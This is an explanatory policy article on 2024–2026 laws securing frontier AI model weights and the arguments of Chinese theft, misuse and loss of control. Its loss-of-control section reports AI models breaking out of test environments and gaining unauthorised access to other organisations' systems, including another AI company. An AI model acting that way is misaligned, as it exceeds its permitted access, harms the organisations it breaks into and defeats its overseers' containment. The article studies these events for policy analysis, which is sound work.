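# Laws and rules on securing frontier AI model weights, 2024–2025, and the arguments behind them

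## Model weights, who might steal them, and the rules covered here

Model-weight security is the protection of trained AI models against unauthorized copying. In 2024 and 2025, the European Union, California and New York adopted laws that bear on it, and the US government issued an export control on weights and then declined to enforce it. Three different fears lay behind these rules: that China would steal American models, that anyone who stole one could use it for mass harm, and that a model might escape its developer's control. The texts often don't make clear which fear motivated the lawmakers. This matters because each fear points to a different attacker, and a defence that stops a criminal gang may not stop an intelligence service.

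### What a thief gets

A large AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights (EU texts call them parameters), which determine how the model responds to any input. During training, software repeatedly runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) describes weights as billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy of the model.

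Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent for roughly 750 words of text. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, but RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights and could be inferred from them. Hardware is a modest obstacle, because the largest models fill terabytes, far more than a home computer can run, and a thief without a data centre would have to rent one.

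Someone who steals a model's weights leaves most of the developer's safeguards behind. A developer that sells access online keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can filter questions and answers, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. It can do none of this for a stolen copy. The US telecommunications agency NTIA makes the same point about models with published weights, which users run on their own or rented machines, limiting anyone's ability to monitor misuse. A stolen model does keep its training to refuse certain requests, but anyone with access to the weights can undo that with a little further training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could remove these safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale.

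The owner also cannot get a stolen model back. A company can change a stolen password or cancel a stolen card, but a copied file still works after the owner discovers the loss, and the thief can copy it again. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Because copies cannot be recalled, guarding any one copy of a public model achieves nothing, so the rules cover unreleased weights, meaning those the developer has not offered for public download.

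The lead a thief gains by stealing a model shrinks over time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match a stolen model two years later with an eighth of the original computing. But the stolen model's capability to do harm does not shrink, at least until the world has built defences against it.

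### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's May 2024 report supplied much of the vocabulary for what followed. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials, and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights. They included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases.

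The 38 routes fall into nine groups:

- running unauthorised code, for instance through a software flaw unknown to the vendor
- taking over existing credentials, by tricking staff or cracking passwords
- undermining the access control system itself
- going around that system, for instance by finding a second, less protected copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as training an imitation on the model's outputs
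- reaching data or networks in unusual ways, including reading the signals that hardware gives off
- physical entry, up to armed break-in and military takeover
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, including bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate

Strong defences against one group of attack routes do not make up for weak defences against another, so a developer with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer. Experts scored how feasible each of the 38 routes was for five classes of attacker. They judged eight routes likely infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for one or both of the stronger two. A company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against those eight.

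RAND derived five security levels, SL1 to SL5, from the five classes of attacker. Each level is the protection a developer needs to withstand the corresponding class. The figures below for people, time and money are upper bounds for a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted them unchanged in 2026.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | Examples of the protection |
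|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, encryption in transit, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
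| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million, with state resources | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion, with access built up over decades | A network cut off from the outside world, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

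The line between non-state and state-level attackers falls between SL3 and SL4. A state-level attacker here means a government intelligence or military service, or a group with comparable means. A developer at SL3 can expect to hold off a well-organised criminal gang, but not a foreign intelligence service making an ordinary effort, which is the kind of operation SL4 addresses. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 such operations a year. SL5 concerns the handful of targets such a state wants most.

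In practice the line is less clear than the table suggests. RAND graded operations by their resources, so a state agency's low-budget operation ranks lower on the scale. RAND put insiders at SL3 with crime syndicates because the two call for similar levels of investment. But an employee working for a foreign intelligence service, with its money and technical help, plausibly belongs above the line, though the scale has no separate category for that case.

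The experts also agreed less about the upper levels. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the claim that SL3 measures would suffice against everyone to the claim that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. An industry task force has since published a first draft of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), which aims to make SL5 attainable by 2028 or 2029.

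RAND did not say which security level any developer should reach. Its scale matches security measures to types of attacker but does not specify which attackers matter. A legislature cannot decide that without some view of why theft would be bad.

### Three arguments for securing weights

The Chinese-theft argument is that the Chinese state, or firms close to it, will steal American models and so obtain cheaply what American developers spent years and a great deal of money building. *AI Security Priorities* warns more generally that an adversary who steals weights could erase years of technological advantage.

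The catastrophic-misuse argument is that a stolen model could help someone cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. This risk doesn't depend on the thief's nationality, so keeping out terrorists and criminals is valuable even if a determined state could still steal the model.

The loss-of-control argument is that a model might escape its developer, for example by copying its own weights to a computer elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues classify such a model as a distinct form of insider threat and say the defences against it largely overlap with the defences against states.

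### Four kinds of duty

People speak loosely of laws that "require weight security". The instruments of 2024 and 2025 in fact impose four different things.

A duty to protect weights requires the developer to have adequate security, and a regulator can find the security itself inadequate. The EU AI Act imposes this duty for models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls in this category.

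A weaker kind of rule requires developers only to publish how they protect weights. California and New York require large developers to post a frontier AI framework, a document on how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must describe their cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights, but neither state's law sets a required level of security. A developer could apparently comply by accurately describing mediocre protection. However, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the New York law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein.

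A duty to report a theft applies only after the weights are stolen, and its value depends on which thefts it covers. New York's duty covers exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of weights out of the systems meant to hold them, when it "results in death or bodily injury". That provision would not apply if an intelligence service copied a model and quietly studied it.

A ban on transfer prohibits the lawful holder from sending the weights abroad without a licence. Thieves would ignore it, so it helps against theft only indirectly, by limiting where copies can lawfully be kept. As Rozenshtein points out, the weights of a model sold through an online service never leave the developer's servers, so a control on weights would not affect ordinary users. It would affect some foreign employees, because US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

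### The instruments and where they stand

California's law and New York's amended law define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the European threshold. Both states impose their heavier duties only on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Instrument and dates | Legal force | Whom it binds | Kind of duty | Status in late 2026 |
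|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force August 2024 | Binding EU regulation | Providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market | Protect; report serious incidents | Duties apply since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| US export control on weights, January 2025 | Binding federal regulation | Anyone exporting or transferring weights of covered closed models | Ban on transfer without a licence | Commerce dropped enforcement in May 2025 and has since repealed the rule |
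| EU Code of Practice, 10 July 2025 | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with the AI Act | Providers that sign it | Protect; report serious incidents | In use |
| California SB 53, signed 29 September 2025 | Binding state law, with penalties up to $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers (publishing); all frontier developers (reporting) | Publish; report within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
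| New York RAISE Act, signed 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | Binding state law, with penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Large frontier developers (publishing); all frontier developers (reporting) | Publish; report within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027; registration open |

The European dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign it must satisfy the Act by some other adequate means. The California terms come from Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 shortens the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

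New York has begun preparing for the RAISE Act ahead of its start date. The state opened its registration portal in November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Another state law, Illinois's SB 315, starts in 2027, according to the Chip Dispatch article.

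The American export control stayed legally in effect longer than most accounts suggest. It was part of a wider Commerce Department regulation on AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule, and covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not remove the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later, though Commerce was acting as if the rule no longer existed.

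Commerce formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule only in late 2026, as Gayed (2026) reported in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. In practice, the rule's weights control had ended before anyone had to comply with it. The repeal exempted American-headquartered firms in five countries from chip licensing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the same exemption in a chip regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026, so the repeal and that regulation are almost certainly the same action.

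## The arguments for securing weights, and how to tell which one persuaded

The three arguments for weight security rest on different facts. Much of the best evidence for each argument dates from 2026, after lawmakers had adopted most of the rules, so it helps readers judge whether the lawmakers were right but can't explain what persuaded them.

### What thieves are known to have taken

"Stealing AI" can mean copying a model's weights, taking secrets about how a company builds its models, or training another model to imitate its answers. Weight-security rules directly address only the first.

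There seems to be no publicly known case of a foreign state stealing a frontier model's weights. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) gave three examples of thefts from leading AI firms and their suppliers. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of how the company develops its technology. A Google engineer, Linwei Ding, copied confidential files, many of them about AI chips. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies. None of these thieves is known to have taken a model. The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted did involve weights, but those weights ended up on the open internet, and a spy would have kept them secret. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened, because a competent intelligence service would hide its theft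 and the victim might never notice.

The Ding case is the best documented of these thefts, but it supports less than early accounts suggested. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of Google's files to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's AI chips, its network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The department's list of stolen secrets doesn't include weights. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai.

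In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. An FBI official said Ding had stolen on that government's behalf. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), his lawyers had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files.

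In August the trial judge threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence but let the trade-secret counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports a prison sentence of one day less than a year. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The case shows that an insider could carry valuable secrets out of Google for most of a year, but it is no longer a proven theft for the Chinese state.

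Distillation, or copying a model through its answers, is far better documented. The copier gets access to a model as a customer would, sends it huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. According to Toner, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million such exchanges, through over 24,000 accounts, to the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI widened the accusation to six companies and judged that the Chinese government likely knew.

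Some people also call distillation theft. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, attributing part of China's rapid progress to "theft via distillation". But distillation doesn't require access to the weights, so guarding them more closely would not prevent it. The three agencies instead advised companies to watch for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share intelligence. A politician who complains that China is stealing American AI may therefore be describing a problem that weight security can't solve.

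### The Chinese-theft argument, premise by premise

The argument for a law has five premises: China can steal frontier weights, it would do so, the theft would change the balance of power, companies left to themselves won't do enough to prevent it, and a legal mandate would help. Someone can accept the first three and still oppose a law.

The claim that China *can* steal model weights is probably the best supported. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Toner called copying a leading model's weights "non-trivial but possible". The main objection is that stealing documents, as Ding did, is much easier than stealing weights, because two thousand pages take up almost no space, while several terabytes leaving a network should be conspicuous. RAND also noted that most work with a model doesn't require free access to the full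 weights, so a developer can close off many ways of copying them without hampering its staff. This makes theft harder, but it doesn't show that any developer could stop a determined intelligence service.

Whether China *would* steal weights is less certain. The best evidence is the distillation campaigns, which suggest that Chinese companies will break American companies' rules to get at their models' abilities. But breaching terms of service is much less serious than breaking into a network, and a government may know about a campaign without directing it. In April 2026 Toner still listed whether the Chinese government helps with distillation among the questions that US intelligence agencies should investigate. Distillation may also weaken the motive for theft, because it gives a rival some of the same benefit at little risk. It doesn't weaken the motive to steal models that a developer keeps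 for internal use, because outsiders can't query those.

Advocates emphasize these internal models most when they argue that theft would *change the balance of power*. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites estimates that China trails by only 7 to 10 months and warns that stolen internal models could strengthen its military. Toner pointed out that a thief would avoid the cost of training and would also not need a world-class team or months of research.

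The small lead also weakens the argument. The closer Chinese developers already are, the less they gain from a stolen model, and that gain shrinks further as training gets cheaper. A thief also needs chips to run the model widely. And theft may explain only part of China's progress. Toner told senators that Chinese AI scientists are innovative and that distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Five months later, the three agencies claimed that distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy. The agencies may have had intelligence that Toner lacked, but their public account is imprecise about dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, though Anthropic released that model in September 2025.

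The best defense of the argument concerns models that can do AI research. Toner reported that many AI researchers and company heads believe using AI to speed up AI research could set off a runaway feedback loop. If they are right, a stolen model could help whoever stole it build the next one, and a lead of a few months might matter a great deal. How far China could exploit this would still depend on its chip supply.

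The argument that companies *underinvest* in security is that they bear only part of the losses from a theft. RAND noted that developers have always had a commercial reason to guard their models, and that national security gives the public a stake too. It concluded in 2024 that adequate security would take much more investment than companies were on course to make. Banerjee argues in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a set of forum posts on weight security, that attackers wouldn't profit from selling public access to a stolen model. This strengthens the case for underinvestment, because an intelligence service that keeps its copy secret takes no customers away, so a theft that is serious for the country might cost the company little.

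But developers already regard weights as their most valuable property, and some of the security shortfall has causes other than saving money. According to Toner, company lawyers advise limiting cooperation against distillation and other threats for fear of antitrust liability, and state employment law may discourage the intensive vetting that would catch a spy. An order to improve security would not remove either obstacle.

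The remaining premise, that a *mandate would help*, is probably the weakest. A binding rule has the clear advantage of imposing the cost on all large developers at once, so none loses ground to competitors by spending more. It can also let outsiders check a company's choices. RAND worried that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its employer. But a legislature can't simply order defences that experts don't agree on, and a company facing a foreign intelligence service needs information that only governments have. Toner asked Congress mostly for measures other than a mandate, including more sharing of threat intelligence, clearer antitrust guidance and pressure on companies to treat security as a high priority. Requiring a company only to publish a description of its security would do even less to keep spies out, unless publicity shamed it into improving.

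### The catastrophic-misuse argument

The misuse argument also depends on companies underinvesting in security and on a mandate helping, but it doesn't depend on any claim about China. It holds only if a model gives real help with mass harm, someone who intends such harm gets a stolen copy, and equally good help isn't available elsewhere.

The evidence that models have dangerous abilities is strongest for cyberattacks. In June 2026 a US official confirmed that one of Anthropic's Mythos models had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner had said at a hearing that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, the model broke into almost all of those systems within hours. The agency declined to comment. For biological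 weapons, Toner cited the developers' own risk documents, which describe models that might soon enable amateurs to carry out attacks. These warnings are about the future, but companies have little commercial reason to exaggerate them.

The likely thief is harder to identify. States have the means to steal weights but little reason to start an epidemic or to arm people who would. Groups that want mass deaths mostly lack the skill to break into an AI company. Banerjee thinks AI is very unlikely to help weak attackers do this, and that states would be the worse threat even if it did. The first claim looks less certain since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its own models had hacked into another AI company.

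The thief and the attacker also needn't be the same. An employee could post the weights online, or a state could steal a model and then lose control of its copy. Either would make the model available to people who could never have stolen it themselves, so a lawmaker concerned about misuse might also care about theft by states.

The open-model objection would apply even if theft were easy. If anyone can download a model nearly as capable, a terrorist has no need to steal one, and a law protecting the closed model prevents almost no harm. Chinese companies have embraced open-weight models, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say this is closing the gap with the United States. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives made a similar point in June 2026, after the US government restricted Anthropic's newest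 models. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good", and many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security work.

The letter is weaker evidence than it looks, because its signatories wanted the restriction lifted so they could keep using the models, and their comparison included other companies' closed models, which a thief would also have to steal. Even a small gap in ability can matter if it includes the step from finding a flaw to taking over a system. In that case, guarding the weights gives defenders time, perhaps some months, to repair software before similar abilities become free to download.

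Distillation could shorten that time. The three agencies reported that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi-K3 model on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and several of the companies they accused publish the weights of many of their models. Some of a closed model's abilities can therefore reach the public without anyone copying its weights. The objection seems decisive for closed models that open ones have already matched, but much weaker for a model well ahead of them. A law justified by the risk of misuse should distinguish between these two cases.

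### The loss-of-control variant

The loss-of-control argument concerns a model escaping on its own rather than being stolen, which would require the model to be both able and inclined to escape. Events in 2026 made part of this argument less speculative. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company. According to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which had detected the attack before OpenAI said that its models were responsible.

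Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

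These incidents show that a model can get past the boundaries of a test and into real systems. But breaking into someone else's computer is different from copying one's own weights out of the developer's servers, and Claude's mistaken instructions make it hard to infer any wish to escape. Another objection to relying on weight security here is that a model that means harm could do a great deal of it without its weights ever leaving those servers. Limits on how fast data can leave would help prevent escape but not this kind of harm.

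### Encoded, stated and effective reasons

An argument for a rule can be good even if it persuaded no one. People who say a law "is about China" or "is about bioweapons" may mean the purpose its provisions serve, the purpose its sponsors announced, or the reason it passed. These can differ, and establishing each one takes different evidence.

The encoded reason is the purpose that the text serves. The best evidence for it is in the definitions, the exemptions and the events that trigger a duty, which count for more than a preamble because they determine who has to do what. For instance, the injury condition in New York's duty to report stolen weights fits a fear of physical harm better than a fear of espionage, whatever anyone said during the debate. But the text can also mislead, because drafters borrow clauses from earlier bills and a compromise may leave wording that suits nobody's purpose.

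The stated reason is the one sponsors give in speeches, press releases, official explanations and signing statements. It is usually the easiest to find, but sponsors may tailor it to their audience. A sponsor who worries mainly about pandemics might talk about China to a colleague who worries about China, and be sincere without revealing their main reason.

The effective reason is the one that won the votes or the signature. To identify it, we need to know whether the rule would have failed without that argument, and we can rarely tell from the record. Legislators vote on whole bills, in which weight security may take up only a few lines. Some probably never thought about those lines. Others may have had several reasons, any of which would have been enough, and two members who voted the same way may have had different reasons. If nobody objected to the weight-security clause, it could have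 passed without any argument persuading anyone.

It is a little easier to tell which argument persuaded when one official signs a regulation, because fewer people had to be persuaded, but the official's published reason may still differ from the actual one. The most useful evidence comes from bargaining: an amendment after which an opponent changes sides, a veto message followed by a revised bill, or private letters and drafts that become public later.

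Dates can at least rule out some explanations. The Mythos tests, the escapes from testing and the three agencies' accusations all became public after the 2024 and 2025 rules and New York's amendment of March 2026. The Ding verdict came after the 2024 and 2025 rules but before that amendment. By the end of 2025, lawmakers could have known about Ding's indictment, the OpenAI breach, RAND's report and the first accusations that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's models. But the public row over DeepSeek's R1 model, released in early 2025, came too late to influence the EU AI Act.

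### Tests for the reason in the text

If a particular fear shaped a rule, the rule should have features that the other fears would not have produced. The table lists the features to expect from each fear.

| Feature of the rule | Fear of Chinese theft | Fear of catastrophic misuse | Fear of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers listed | State-level attackers | Criminals, terrorists, rogue employees | The model itself |
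| Things protected | Weights, training methods, chip designs and other trade secrets | Mainly the weights | Weights and the systems the model can reach |
| Events that count as incidents | Any copying, including silent copying | Copying that causes or threatens a defined harm | A model evading its developer's controls |
| Harms defined | Loss of national advantage, if any | Deaths, injuries, large-scale damage | Harm from a model acting on its own |
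| Models excused | Those no better than what China already has | Those no better than what anyone can download | Those too weak to escape |

Coverage of trade secrets is the clearest sign that the argument about Chinese theft persuaded policymakers. Toner noted that a secret about training methods may fit in a single sentence, and that researchers who change jobs often carry such secrets in their heads. These secrets are valuable to a rival developer with its own data centres but nearly useless to terrorists, who can't train a frontier model. Omitting trade secrets is weaker evidence of what persuaded a state legislature. Federal law, under which Ding was prosecuted, already punishes their theft, so a legislature afraid of China might have seen no need to mention them.

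A duty to report silent copying fits both the fear of misuse and the fear of Chinese espionage. Someone who fears misuse also has reason to want early warning of a theft, because the stolen copy could do damage later. But if a rule requires a theft to be reported only once somebody has been hurt, fear of Chinese espionage is unlikely to have shaped that duty, since the espionage would succeed without hurting anyone.

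A demand for protection against state-level attackers suggests that the argument about Chinese theft was persuasive, but doesn't prove it, because defences that stop an intelligence service should also stop most criminals. It is much harder to reconcile that argument with a rule that expressly covers only non-state attackers.

A law on catastrophic risk in general may define mass casualties in its opening clauses for reasons unrelated to theft. That definition matters here only if it limits the weight-security duty itself.

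The test about exempted models has a similar complication. A lawmaker worried about misuse would compare a model with those anyone can download, while one worried about China would compare it with what Chinese developers already have. Because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, the two comparisons often give the same answer. When they do, only the wording of the exemption shows which comparison the lawmaker had in mind.

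Many of the most prominent features of these rules fit both main arguments, so they don't help in choosing between them. A bare duty to secure weights fits both. So does a computing threshold, since the most capable models are both the most useful to a rival state and the most dangerous in the wrong hands. Limiting the duty to unreleased weights makes sense on any view, as does attention to insiders, who might work for a foreign service, a gang or themselves. References to cyberattacks are ambiguous because both states and criminals carry them out. The phrase "national security" is also ambiguous, since it covers both a lost military lead and a terrorist attack.

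A clear result on these tests identifies the encoded reason. It is also evidence about the effective reason when the wording changed during negotiation. If legislators added state-level attackers to a bill and several opponents then voted for it, the argument about Chinese theft probably helped persuade them. A clause that did not change between the first draft and the last shows what its drafter had in mind, but very little about why people voted for it.

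## California: SB 53 and the arguments that carried it

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers protect their models against sophisticated attackers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 it passed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, and Newsom signed it. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish how they protect their model weights, but lets them decide how strong the protection should be. Its supporters talked about hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Most mentions of China came from opponents, who did not argue that it might steal weights.

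### What a developer must publish

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework that describes, among other things, its cybersecurity practices for securing "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This clause is the seventh item in a list of ten, section 22757.12(a)(7) in AGORA's archived copy of the Act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

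"Modification" extends the provision beyond theft to sabotage, such as an employee secretly retraining a model. "Internal parties" covers staff who have legitimate access. "Transfer" leaves out distillation, which never moves the weights. "Unreleased" is less clear, and the Act doesn't define it. The Act also makes developers publish each model's "release date". For a model sold online, that is presumably the day customers got access, so a developer might argue that its weights count as released. That reading would exempt most of the models worth stealing. The more natural reading is that weights stay unreleased until the developer lets other people download them.

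The clause sets no minimum standard for the practices. It specifies no attacker to defend against, no technical standard and no security level of the kind RAND proposed. The first item on the same list comes closest to a benchmark, but it too only requires developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". RAND's experts had also reached no consensus on how to stop state attackers.

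The thresholds also leave gaps. The 10^26-operation threshold for a frontier model includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The $500 million revenue test includes the developer's affiliates and is based on the previous calendar year. An independent start-up that trains a frontier model with investors' money but has few sales therefore doesn't have to publish anything about its weight security, even if the model is an attractive target for theft. It must still report serious incidents and publish a short report on each model, covering matters such as the model's languages and intended uses. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

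### Why the clause still has some force

A large developer must "comply with" its framework as well as publish it. If a company's framework promises hardware limits on how fast data can leave its servers and the company never installs them, it has broken the law even if nobody steals anything. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The Act also forbids a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

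The Attorney General is most likely to learn of a broken promise from an employee. The Act protects staff responsible for managing the risk of "critical safety incidents" if they report a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority. For these protections, such incidents include unauthorised access to weights that causes death, injury or damage to property. An engineer who secures the weights probably qualifies, and could report that the company's actual defences fall short of its published ones.

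A company can still withdraw a promise it finds too expensive, as long as it publishes the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. The duty to comply also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones, because it is much easier to show that a developer failed to stop a named class of attacker than that it failed to provide "appropriate safeguards". This gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep the security section short. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, so the publicity of a lawsuit would probably hurt more.

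Outsiders may see very little of the security section. A developer may redact whatever it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law, and details of how it protects its model weights are easier to justify redacting than most. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's provision letting the Attorney General see the full document on request, so the Attorney General would presumably have to rely on ordinary powers of investigation.

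### When a stolen model counts as an incident

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering them. Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of model weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York's law sets the same condition, so neither law's incident reporting rule covers espionage that injures no one.

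The 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers doesn't fill this gap, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, which don't include a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Read literally, the Act would not require a company to warn anyone even if it learned that terrorists had its model and were about to use it, though the company would very likely do so anyway.

Even after an injury, the reporting duty applies only once the developer discovers the theft, the harm and the link between them. A biological attack might come a year after the theft, with no sign of which model the attackers had used. The duty will therefore rarely apply to weight theft, and it can't serve as an early warning.

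### From a duty to protect to a duty to describe

SB 1047 had gone much further. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer, before it began training a covered model, to implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. A covered model was one that used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. The protections would have had to be appropriate to the model's risks, including those "from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

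Security specialists use "advanced persistent threat" for an attacker that gets into a network and stays there, usually a state-backed hacking group. The bill defined it more broadly, as "an adversary with sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources" that can combine cyber, physical and deceptive methods, typically to extract information or sabotage an organisation. A rich criminal syndicate could fit that definition, but the bill plainly covered the kind of attacker that RAND places above SL3. An early text, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, already defined the term, so the drafters had this attacker in mind early.

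SB 1047's drafters apparently wanted protection against state-level attackers because of the damage that misuse of a stolen model could do, whoever stole it, rather than because they feared Chinese theft in particular. The bill's findings cite the dangers of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and of weapons "with cyber-offensive capabilities", without mentioning a foreign state. The "critical harms" it aimed to prevent were mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage, and comparable disasters, but not the loss of a technological lead. Theft or "escape" of the weights counted as a reportable incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of such a harm, and the word "escape" fits the loss-of-control argument.

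*A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, a forum post from the weeks when the bill was on its way to Newsom, argued that the clause asked for the impossible, because attackers can exploit both software and people, and no organisation can keep out a patient and dedicated one. The post complained that the bill put the whole burden on AI companies and none on the vendors whose flawed software lets attackers in. It added that the outside auditor the bill required could become a way in, since staff would readily open an attachment from their own auditor.

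Readers of the post replied that the bill required appropriate protections and didn't punish a company just for being robbed. The author answered that investigators would almost certainly blame the company after any break-in. The readers seem to be right about the text, especially since the final bill included the word "reasonable", which was missing from the version of the clause that the post quoted. But the author had a point about hindsight, because a court would judge whether the defences were reasonable only after they had failed.

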